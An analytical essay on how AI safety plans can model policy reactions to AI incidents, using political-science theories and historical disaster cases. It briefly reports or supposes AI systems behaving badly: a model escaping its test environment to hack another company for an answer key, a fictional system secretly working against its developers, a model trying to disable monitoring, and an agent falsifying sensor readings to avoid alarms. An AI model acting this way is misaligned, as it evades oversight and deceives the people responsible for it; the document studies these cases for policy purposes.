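# Policy reactions to AI incidents and how safety plans can model them

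## Safety plans and the assumption that politics stays fixed

A safety plan is a published account of what AI developers, governments or researchers should do to avoid catastrophe from advanced AI. These plans usually concern transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Every plan depends partly on politics, because laws and treaties affect how much time developers can spend on safety. Many authors nonetheless assume that existing laws will stay the same, although lawmakers sometimes change them after something goes wrong.

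Suppose the leading AI company has nearly finished a very powerful system and plans to test it for a year before release. If the law stays as it is, the company could lose its lead during that year, because rivals don't have to wait and one of them may release a comparable but less tested system in month eight. But suppose another company's AI agent disables a hospital chain's computers in month three, patients die, and by month seven a legislature requires every developer to pass an outside test before release. Rivals then have to wait too, so the leader loses very little by testing for a year. The legislature might instead ban AI in hospitals, which would leave the race between developers unchanged, or the government might take over the leading company to get a military version sooner. The same plan would have a very different chance of working in each case.

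An accident of roughly this kind is no longer hard to imagine. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how, in July 2026, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key.

Three kinds of event can set off a political reaction. In an accident, an AI system does harm that nobody intended. In a case of misuse, a person does harm with the system's help. In a capability surprise, a release or demonstration shows that AI can do something most observers did not expect yet, even if nobody is hurt. The term "AI incident" covers accidents, misuse and unintended actions by AI systems, including near misses. Any of the three kinds of event can become a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible to people who can act on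 it. Whether it does depends as much on those people as on the event. One legislator may see an AI system's breakout from a test environment as a preview of something worse, while another may see it as a software bug.

Economists call a quantity exogenous if a model takes it as given and endogenous if the model explains it. A safety plan treats policy as exogenous if it assumes that the events it describes won't affect policy, and as endogenous if it derives policy from those events, including incidents and the planners' own actions. Deriving policy requires a reaction function, which is a rule giving the likely policy response to each kind of event, with its probability, delay and direction.

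Foreign policy gives some reason for safety plans to account for political change. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) notes that the September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Officials could foresee many of the trends behind these events, but the events still upset their plans. Chorev and Predd chose these cases because the plans were upset, so the cases do not show how often plans survive.

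### Politics held near the present

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a method for thinking about AI strategy called nearcasting. A nearcast is a plan or forecast that assumes transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. His *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022) follows an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year. They have between six months and two years to make it safe before anyone else is likely to deploy a rival system.

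Karnofsky then adds a regulator called IAIA, a hypothetical international AI agency that tracks transformative AI projects and acts to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. It might be a private nonprofit or a body backed by a treaty. Karnofsky assumes that IAIA exists, with no accident or parliamentary vote leading to its creation. He also assumes that IAIA and Magma both act well and trust each other, and acknowledges that this is a rosy setup, chosen to bring out as many strategies as possible. The scenario therefore takes its politics as given, both in keeping the rest of the world close to the present and in assuming the one large political change.

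Karnofsky describes parts of a reaction function, mostly in footnotes. Karnofsky generally pictures IAIA as a flexible body, with no fixed rule that a verifiable event X triggers an action Y, though Congress might authorise the president in advance to act on its recommendations. Policy changes should also come more easily if experts have already worked out the details. But Karnofsky worries that if someone approaches governments clumsily about a dangerous AI project, those governments may conclude that they should deploy the most advanced systems they can before their rivals do.

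One reasonable argument for assuming that politics stays fixed is that the sooner transformative AI comes, the less time politics has to change. The assumption is therefore most accurate in the scenarios that leave people least time to prepare. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* similarly distinguishes two paths. On the first, a "silent" intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI), human-level AI arrives in a world whose main institutions have not changed drastically. On the second, AI greatly boosts the economy first and is a much bigger political issue by the time anyone can build human-level systems. A planner who assumes fixed politics is in effect betting on the first path.

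By 2026 that assumption looked weaker than it had in 2022. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, notes that AI policy played no part in the 2024 US presidential election and predicts that it will be the top issue in 2028. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes prospective Democratic candidates avoiding a question about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed pause, while many Republicans who had been close to AI companies tried to show that they now opposed them. A nearcast written now would therefore start from different political conditions, although these are not changes in the law and McGuire's forecast may be wrong. Karnofsky half expected such a shift, and hoped that people would learn something by repeating the exercise and comparing the results.

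### Politics as a setting

Another approach is to write a separate plan for each political situation, since a single plan can be fragile. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* identifies eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work, and its author considers that plan the best from any frontier company. If each condition had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all eight would hold about 43 percent of the time. An unstated ninth condition, that the political setting does not change, would lower the figure further.

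The same essay, *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, prefers the approach of Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, whose report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers how each of four possible futures could end well. They favour a strategy called "Off Switch and Halt", which, according to the essay, depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways to succeed. In October 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out four plans for different levels of political will, from A for the most to D for the least.

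This approach treats political will as a parameter that the reader sets at the start. That is a clear improvement on assuming a single level of political will, since it shows which actions are useful at several levels. It does not address how likely each level is, or what happens if the level changes partway through. The second gap matters more for incidents, because a company that has used up its lead, expecting no help from government, cannot get it back when an accident makes governments willing to slow everyone down.

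### Politics that events change

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) allows politics to change over the course of its scenario, which follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through an accelerating race with China. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and they circulate a memo. In October, someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*.

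The document quickly sets off a political reaction, although nobody has died, partly because it tells the public for the first time that a system like Agent-4 exists. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House, already nervous, expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials, which must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

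Earlier in the story, reactions come too late or make things worse. In February the president decides not to nationalise OpenBrain and only adds security requirements to its defence contract, but China steals the company's best model before these can help. The theft leads to American cyberattacks on China's leading AI company and strengthens the sense of an arms race. In July OpenBrain's American competitors lobby for rules to slow it down, but OpenBrain already has the president's support.

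Even the October reaction is slow compared with AI progress. By then OpenBrain makes as much progress in AI algorithms every week as ordinary research would make in a year, so a committee that needs four weeks to start work faces a system about four years more advanced.

The scenario has two endings that branch from the committee's decision, and the same warning shot precedes both. In one, the race continues. In the other, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and shuts it down. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, then looked for the likeliest way for humans to stay in control. Roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario, so it is a considered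 guess about how officials would behave, but officials may not know either. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes an interview in which JD Vance, the US vice president, was willing to discuss the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance answered, "I don't know. That's a good question."

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The plan is explicitly a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that several "Mythos moments", a reference to a model from the AI company Anthropic, convince the US government that the situation is out of hand. *AI 2040* therefore models what prompts the government to act, but it stipulates that America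 makes only good choices from then on, while China and everyone else behave as they naturally would.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects that authors who want to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political transformation it needs. He reports that individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that in their analysis the agreement has about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being badly impaired within ten years. If the first figure covers only reaching a deal, the chance of a deal that also stays in good shape for the decade is roughly 2 to 8 percent. A plan may be worth recommending even at low odds, but anyone deciding how much effort to put into this one, rather than into plans for less cooperative worlds, needs to know what changes those odds.

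A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement objected that the plan leaves out nationalization, although the United States has legal powers and precedents for it. The reader argued that if voters come to fear AI and dislike AI companies, the simplest promise a politician can make is that the government will take the companies over.

### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that forecasters tend to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they can see coming. Schubert calls this tendency "sleepwalk bias".

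Schubert suggests two reasons why people overlook how others will respond to a threat. First, extending a trend is easier than reasoning about how people will try to stop it. Second, people do not distinguish predictions, which state what the speaker would bet on, from warnings, which state what the speaker expects if nobody acts. A warning read as a prediction is too pessimistic. Speakers also have a motive to blur the two. Everyone knows that somebody will act, so "disaster is likely" moves an audience more than "disaster is likely if we do nothing". If the prediction prompts people to prevent the disaster, it turns out to be false.

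Schubert's examples include Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing effective to avert revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin and exhausted resources, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Schubert says that most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

The obvious trouble is that these are successes, and anyone can draw up the opposite list. One commenter did. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War, the *Titanic*'s crew had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats, and traders before 2008 trusted the authorities to prevent a crash. Schubert's reply was fair, as far as it goes. The claim is about forecasts, so a disaster counts against it only if forecasters had expected people to act and were wrong. (The traders' trust in the authorities does look like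 that.)

Some disasters that seem to have been averted may also never have been coming, and others may have been avoided by luck. Another commenter doubted that the peaceful end of the Soviet Union, which surprised nearly everyone, is an example of people foreseeing a nuclear war and avoiding it.

A third commenter asked for a representative sample of predictions and warnings. That is the right test, and it would require comparing the share of looming disasters that forecasters expected people to neglect with the share that people did neglect. Schubert has neither figure, so the argument gives a reason to suspect a bias but no estimate of its size.

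Schubert added a list after reading the comments that is more useful for a planner. It says sleepwalking is more likely when the catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react, when people cannot easily tell whether it is coming (Schubert names human-level AI as a possible case), when voters have more pressing worries, when the parties who would have to cooperate are in conflict or each hope the others will bear the burden, and when the technical problem turns out to be harder than it looked. AI under race conditions could meet all of these conditions, and in *AI 2027* it meets most of them. *The lethal reality hypothesis* adds that feedback loops are generally loose for existential threats, because there are no small extinctions to learn from. Schubert's reasoning therefore applies to AI best where smaller and slower harms come first.

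### What a planner would need to know

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a follow-up to Schubert, recommends conditional predictions to avoid this problem. These state what will happen if people act and what will happen if they do not. A reaction function is a set of such predictions, and it contains four unknowns.

A safety plan can model whether an incident leads to a policy reaction, how fast the reaction comes, and what direction it takes. The response lag runs from the incident to the day a resulting rule takes practical effect, so hearings and speeches do not end it. A misfire is a reaction that targets the wrong cause, costs more than it saves, or makes the danger worse. The same event can push policy in opposite directions. Proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak, for instance, might have led countries to restrict the type of research involved,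 or to expand their own in secret.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a fatal AI accident has a 40 percent chance of producing a binding law, three in four such laws address the right cause, and half of those take effect before transformative AI arrives. The accident then has a 15 percent chance of producing a useful law in time. Assuming that politics stays fixed amounts to setting this probability at zero, while expecting the first serious accident to make governments act sensibly amounts to setting it close to 100 percent.

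The last unknown is whether planners can change any of the other three. Karnofsky thought that working out the details in advance would make a policy change easier. Alexander presents Plan A with a similar idea from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that whoever has a plausible plan ready in a crisis will shape the future. But Schubert points out that optimistic predictions may defeat themselves, just as pessimistic ones do. A planner who relies on governments to react may stop doing the work that would have made them react well.

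## How political science explains which shocks change policy

Political scientists have long asked why one disaster leads to a new law while another, just as deadly, leads to nothing. Four of their theories are directly relevant to a reaction function. They address which proposals become law when people are paying attention, how sudden disasters affect that process, why policy barely changes for years and then changes a lot, and how fear of a risk can grow out of proportion to it. All four are based mainly on American cases, and none was designed for AI.

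### Ready proposals and short windows

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy. He found that noticing a problem, looking for solutions and choosing the best one can happen in any order, and that different people often do each.

He borrowed this idea from the "garbage can" model of organisations, published in 1972. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), that model treats organisations partly as collections of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". For example, a professor who has spent ten years arguing for licences for AI developers already has a solution when an AI system causes an accident, and the accident provides an occasion to promote it.

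Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials think they should do something about. They may notice a condition because a statistic gets worse, an existing programme disappoints or a sudden event occurs. Even then, somebody usually has to persuade them that it is a problem for government.

In the policy stream, civil servants, academics and interest groups develop proposals, often over years. According to Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *From policy theory to application*, a proposal survives only if it is technically feasible, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost and has some chance of being accepted by decision-makers. Its supporters usually have to revise it and get colleagues used to it, a process Kingdon called softening up.

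The politics stream consists of the government and parliament, organised interests and the national mood. Politicians act on what they believe the mood to be, and they can misjudge it. They also pay more attention when their jobs are at risk. Gerhard Schröder's first government in Germany had promised to cut unemployment to a specific number, but according to Herweg and colleagues it did not address the issue until half a year before the next election.

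A policy window is a short period in which a major policy change is politically possible. Cairney and Jones (2016) explain in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* that all three streams must come together during that period for policy to change markedly. An accident can open a window by drawing attention to a problem, and an election can open one by changing who governs.

Somebody still has to connect the problem to a proposal and the proposal to people in power. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues) treats them as indispensable to making these connections. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, because they can use an opportunity but not create one. Herweg and colleagues add that a minister or influential legislator must also be willing to assemble a majority.

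Attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out options, so Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that people may need to produce solutions before the attention arrives. Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. This supports Milton Friedman's advice to have a plan ready for a crisis, but it also suggests how policy responses misfire, because the proposal that is ready when a window opens may have little to do with the accident that opened it.

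### Attention without learning

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, limits the term to disasters. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, does harm or suggests future harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to elites and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will get. In his own work, he looks for effects over the following two years.

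The last condition matters for AI. If a company discovers in testing that its model tried to disable a monitoring system, the company knows before anyone else and can decide when and how to describe the event. A disclosure three months later fits the definition poorly, even if the behaviour was alarming. An AI failure that kills fifty people in one afternoon fits it much better, and would probably get more attention than fifty separate deaths over a year. Kingdon compared plane crashes with car accidents in the same way, and noted that two events close together reinforce each other.

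Interest groups then compete over what the event means. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, finds that they often try to expand the issue or contain it. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, environmental groups named specific spills before Congress, while oil companies preferred to discuss spills in general. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which did no visible damage, the industry argued that its safety systems had worked. An AI developer that stopped a runaway agent within an hour could make the same argument.

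An event can draw attention without anyone learning what went wrong. *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), also by Birkland, distinguishes policy change from policy learning, in which people use what an event reveals about its causes to improve policy. Birkland at first thought that focusing events clarified causes and so narrowed the debate. By 2019 Birkland considered this incomplete at best, and argued that an event first increases the number of explanations and proposals, which politics and law then narrow.

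That reduction favours what is feasible, which may not be what is relevant. After the Columbine school shooting, people blamed guns, video games, parents and much else. Congress chose harsher penalties and money for school security, partly because it could legislate on them. After the September 11 attacks, it passed the Patriot Act before any commission had investigated, and the political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years.

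Learning is more likely when useful ideas already exist, a condition listed in *Lessons of Disaster*. An official inquiry may not help. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that "lessons learned" reports often serve to prove that somebody in authority has done something, and contain little about real causes. In a later chapter, summarised in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, he finds some evidence that American state and local governments learn from disasters, though rarely.

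### Long stability and sudden change

A government cannot debate every issue at once, so it leaves most of them to small groups of specialists. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "policy monopoly" for an arrangement in which a single interest dominates such a group. A policy monopoly depends on the policy having a simple, favourable public image. Civilian nuclear power had such an image while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise.

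While a monopoly lasts, it dampens pressure for change. Specialists bargain over small adjustments and outsiders stay away. If the image changes, as it did when opponents of nuclear power drew attention to its dangers, other politicians begin to feel entitled to intervene. Campaigners who fail in one institution can try another, such as a different committee, a court or a state legislature. News coverage, public concern and official hearings start to reinforce one another.

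American crime policy followed this pattern in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans naming it as the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then diverged. Institutions created during such a surge of attention generally remain after the public has lost interest.

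The theory is called punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long stability broken by sudden change. The size of a policy change need not match the size of the event before it. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile, where a steady fall of grains causes many small landslides and a few huge ones. A modest AI accident could therefore have large effects if support for the existing policy was already weakening, while a much worse accident a few years earlier, when that support was still strong, could have almost no effect.

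Kingdon thought ideas needed years of softening up, but Cairney and Jones point out that in Baumgartner and Jones's theory, a radical idea can succeed quickly in an institution with no commitment to the existing policy.

The best evidence for the theory comes from budgets. If governments adjusted smoothly to new circumstances, yearly changes in spending should roughly follow a bell curve. Baumgartner and colleagues examined yearly percentage changes in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. They found more tiny and very large changes than a bell curve would produce, and fewer moderate ones. By 2006, researchers had found the same pattern in every public budget they had examined, including those of Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium.

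The shape alone does not establish the cause, because any mixture of many calm years and a few turbulent ones can produce it, whether the turbulence comes from shifts in attention or from wars and recessions. Laws and budgets also change in sharper bursts than news coverage, hearings and bill introductions do. This is better evidence about the cause, because we would expect it if the difficulty of passing anything holds back change until enough pressure builds up.

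### How alarm spreads

The main theory of overreaction comes from Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Deer caused 500,000 car collisions in the United States in 1996, killing 100 people. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that Americans nonetheless fear industrial waste dumps more because the news covers waste dumps heavily and seldom mentions deer.

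An availability cascade begins when a vivid event gets people talking, and two motives keep it going. The first is the wish to be right. If three friends believe that Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood built around a chemical dump, is causing cancer, a woman with no information of her own may believe it too. The second is the wish for approval. One of those friends may privately doubt the claim but endorse it to avoid seeming callous. The woman doesn't know about the doubt, so she treats the endorsement as evidence.

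Doubters meet fewer and fewer people who share their doubts, and some eventually change their minds. Campaigners, companies or officials may also publicise further incidents to keep attention on the issue. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, and think many, perhaps most, of them more or less believe what they say. Availability entrepreneurs try to create the kind of opportunity for policy change that Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs wait for.

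Cascades can be useful when they overcome apathy about a serious problem, but the same social pressure can also suppress a justified warning. If people who worry about a danger get a reputation as fanatics, others who privately agree will keep quiet, and the warning will seem to have less support than it has. Under this theory, AI could therefore end up with too little regulation as well as too much.

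The concept of an availability cascade is harder to apply to AI than to Love Canal, because calling a reaction excessive requires an independent estimate of the risk. Kuran and Sunstein could compare public fears with scientific data on the chemicals. Nobody has comparable data on the chance that an advanced AI system will escape human control, so anyone who dismisses public alarm as a cascade is already assuming that the danger is small.

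They recommend peer review, cost-benefit analysis, a public database of risks and more protection from popular pressure for civil servants. These remedies would stop some bad rules, but some would also lengthen the response lag for good ones.

### One accident under four theories

Suppose an AI agent runs the water treatment plant of a city of 300,000 people. Its operators tell it to cut costs, so it lowers the dose of disinfectant and falsifies the readings that would have set off an alarm. Eleven people die. Officials and the public learn the cause on the same day.

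There are three competing proposals. A trade union has an old bill that would require a human operator on every shift. It is cheap, and the government doesn't mind it. A senator has a detailed bill that would require outside tests of advanced AI systems before release, but the governing party opposes it. A television presenter demands a ban on AI in all public utilities, but nobody has drafted one.

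| Theory | Does anything pass? | Which proposal wins? | How long does attention last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three streams | Yes, if someone in power sponsors a ready proposal | The staffing bill | Until another problem displaces it, perhaps within weeks |
| Focusing events | Possibly, depending on which groups mobilise and how well | One within the legislature's powers, probably the staffing bill | It varies, with most effects visible within two years |
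| Punctuated equilibrium | Very little if specialists still control AI policy, a great deal if they were already losing control | Small adjustments in the first case, the testing bill or something broader in the second | Briefly, though any new agency remains |
| Availability cascades | Yes, if alarm drowns out doubt | The ban, because it matches the vivid harm | As long as campaigners can keep the story alive |

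The theories differ most on whether the ban would succeed. Kingdon would expect it to fail, since nobody has worked out whether it covers billing software or what small towns would do without their systems. Baumgartner and Jones would give it some chance in an institution new to the subject, such as a state legislature's health committee. In a cascade, the ban's crudeness might hardly matter, because legislators who raised practical objections would look indifferent to eleven deaths.

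Passing the staffing bill would fit Kingdon's and Birkland's theories, but it would not fix the problem, because a human operator looking at falsified readings would have seen nothing wrong. The obvious remedy is sensors that the agent cannot alter, which none of the three proposals includes. If policymakers learned from the accident in Birkland's sense, this remedy would appear as a fourth proposal, probably from the investigators, but the staffing bill might well have passed by the time they reported.

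Before an accident, a planner could look up some of what decides the outcome, including which bills exist, who would sponsor them and whether specialists still control AI policy. The start of a cascade is much harder to anticipate. Kuran and Sunstein cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else had given it, but far less often if one other person dissented. Whether the first engineer on television sounds calm or frightened could therefore have a real effect on whether a cascade starts.

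### Forecasts that could be wrong

Policy windows are easy to identify in retrospect. If a law passes after an accident, a scholar can say that the streams met, and if no law passes, that the politics were not ready. An explanation that fits both results can't be used to predict which one will happen. Herweg and colleagues cite the complaint that the streams framework serves as a "deus ex machina" in after-the-fact arguments, and political scientist Paul Sabatier's 2007 objection that it was difficult to falsify. Birkland accepts a similar limit in his own theory of how events influence policy, which he describes as "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains only what has already happened.

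Decades of use have not solved the problem. Cairney and Jones reviewed 41 applications of Kingdon's framework, mostly from a list chosen by one of the framework's leading scholars, and found that few were theoretically sophisticated. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) argues that the flexibility that makes the framework popular is also its weakness.

Herweg and colleagues partly solve this problem by defining readiness in terms that researchers can check. They count the policy stream as ready if at least one proposal meets the survival criteria, and the political stream as ready if a key policymaker actively supports a proposal and is willing to build a majority for it. Their core hypothesis is that the agenda is more likely to change if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur pushes the issue, although a proposal that reaches the agenda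 must still pass through further steps to become law.

They also want researchers to study windows that closed without result, which most studies have neglected. One exception is a study that compared four political windows and two problem windows between 1974 and 1992, before British Rail was privatised in 1993.

The same criteria could support a forecast about AI. Suppose an analyst publishes a judgment every three months on whether the streams are ready for AI legislation, and twenty serious AI incidents follow, ten in periods judged ready and ten in periods judged not ready. If legislators seriously consider a bill after six of the incidents in ready periods but only one of the others, the framework has some predictive value. If they do so after four incidents in each group, the framework has shown no predictive value, and the analyst cannot explain the failures by saying that the politics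 were not ready.

Kingdon and Birkland also give reason to expect that the main provisions of any law passed soon after an accident will have been proposed before it. A law built around a new idea would be evidence against their theories. If thousands of proposals are in circulation, the test is too easy because almost any law will resemble one of them, so a forecaster should say in advance which few are most likely to pass. Birkland adds that the range of proposals should widen after an event and then narrow, and suggests that events may attract less attention if they become frequent. Researchers can check both claims by counting bills, witnesses and news stories.

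Punctuated equilibrium theory can forecast the pattern across many policy changes, but not the next change. Baumgartner and colleagues write that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". But if the budget pattern holds for AI regulation, a plan that assumes moderate tightening after every serious incident will usually be wrong, because most incidents will change almost nothing and a few will change a great deal.

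Cascades are the hardest to forecast. Kuran and Sunstein concede that early observers might predict the opposite of what happens, and that insignificant events can decide the result. Testing the mechanism is easier than predicting the outcome. If people are exaggerating their alarm to win approval, they should sound less worried in anonymous surveys than in public. If they are copying others for lack of information, those who know the technology well should change their views least. A pollster could check both within weeks of an accident, while legislators were still deciding what to do.

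## What followed past disasters: case histories

Past nuclear accidents offer support both to people who expect an AI disaster to bring new rules and to people who doubt it. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months. After Fukushima, an accident with the same severity rating, they agreed only on a nonbinding plan. To learn from such examples, a planner has to know what people had prepared before each disaster, how long the response took and whether the new rule addressed what had gone wrong.

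### Laws already on the way

In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern United States wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and very effective drug against streptococcal infections. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and sent out 633 shipments.

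*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) reports that 105 people died from a drug containing diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and that no rule required the company that sold it to test it for toxicity first. Officials could seize the stock only because it was labeled an "elixir", a word for solutions that contain alcohol, and it had none.

Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June, five years after the original bill was introduced, though short accounts usually say that the deaths produced the law. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft that bill in the spring of 1933, describes its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland introduced it in June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it first. Makers of patent medicines fought the government's power to seize a product in many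 places at once, and sided with a rival agency that wanted to keep control of advertising. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, wanted judges to be able to overrule official limits on poison residues. The Senate passed versions of the bill in 1935 and 1937 and the House passed one in 1936, but they could not agree on a text. Cavers thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and that its supporters were fighting to keep it from passing in a useless form.

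The deaths led Congress to add one important section to the law. Before the end of 1937 Copeland introduced a separate bill that barred a drug from interstate trade unless experts generally recognised it as safe or its maker held an official finding that it was not unsafe. The Senate passed this bill without debate, and a fuller House version became part of the larger law. Cavers thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier bills.

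In 1933 the drafters kept the existing system, in which officials acted only after a violation. Cavers still believed in 1938 that Congress would not have accepted anything as ambitious as general licensing. The poisonings made a limited form of licensing possible. Kingdon's view that proposals need years of preparation therefore fits most of the act, but not its section on new drugs.

About a hundred deaths from an untested solvent persuaded Congress to require safety checks on new drugs, but they did much less to help the rest of the bill. In March 1938, about five months after the poisonings, the bill's supporters lost the fight over advertising, which Congress left to the Federal Trade Commission with weaker penalties than they wanted. That spring a House committee approved a court-review clause that the Secretary of Agriculture said would practically nullify the bill's main provisions,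 and negotiators from the two chambers softened the clause only at the end.

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938. The section on new drugs, which the disaster inspired, took effect at once, for a response lag of eight or nine months. Most of the other sections took effect a year later, but the disaster didn't inspire them, so it makes little sense to measure their lag from it.

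Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) is about the same act. They observe that scholars routinely say regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals, although these events have little in common. Their examples include Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the thousands of birth defects that the sedative thalidomide caused. In the usual account, a dramatic event provokes a public outcry, which pushes elected officials to act.

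Cavers's account doesn't fit that story well. He complained that the public hardly knew the bill existed. As far as he could find, the *New York Times* mentioned it on the front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The poisonings may well have horrified readers who had never heard of the bill. Both chambers asked for official reports on the deaths, so the deaths may have influenced legislators directly, without much of a public campaign.

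Governments reached their agreement on the ozone layer in a similar way, although a discovery hurried them rather than an accident. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. The chemical industry lobbied against regulation for the next ten years, mostly successfully. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of the gases.

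By 1985 much of the groundwork for a treaty on ozone-depleting substances was in place. The UN Environment Programme had set up a framework for negotiations. DuPont, a chemical company that had opposed regulation, had developed substitutes it could sell at a profit, so a worldwide phase-out now suited it. The treaty let governments begin with modest limits and tighten them later. Ronald Reagan's administration generally disliked regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing and pressed for a strong agreement. Countries have since phased out about 98 percent of these substances, compared with 1990 levels.

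The Montreal Protocol was signed two years after the ozone hole was reported and thirteen years after Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. A planner's estimate of how fast governments react therefore depends heavily on which date counts as the warning. AI has the same problem, since researchers often describe a danger years before anyone demonstrates it.

### Three nuclear accidents

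On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault, equipment failures and operator errors caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the radiation releases as small, with no detectable health effects. About 140,000 people left the area anyway. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

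President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, which reported that October and recommended replacing the five-member body that ran the NRC with a single administrator. The commission found that people inside and outside the agency had repeatedly studied and criticised it, with little improvement. Much of the diagnosis was therefore available before the accident.

Carter made smaller changes than Kemeny had recommended. The White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* kept the commissioners in charge of policy and put their chairman in charge of daily operations and emergencies. The NRC also tightened its requirements for emergency planning, operator training and the design of equipment that people have to use under pressure.

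The industry moved at least as fast as the government. Kemeny's commission had recommended that companies develop their own standards of excellence, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by NEI, the industry's trade association. INPO inspects plants and compares their performance, relying mainly on peer pressure among the companies that pay for it. Creating it didn't require an act of Congress, which probably helps explain the speed. The companies also had good reason to fear that another accident would hurt them all.

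Other countries learned from the Three Mile Island accident without signing any international agreement. NucNet's *Three Mile Island led to sweeping and permanent changes* describes new training, instruments and emergency drills in France. It also reports that the accident sped up a plan by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, to send teams of experts to review plants. The reviews began in 1982 and took place only at the host country's invitation. The accident hurt no other country and exposed failures that the United States could correct by itself.

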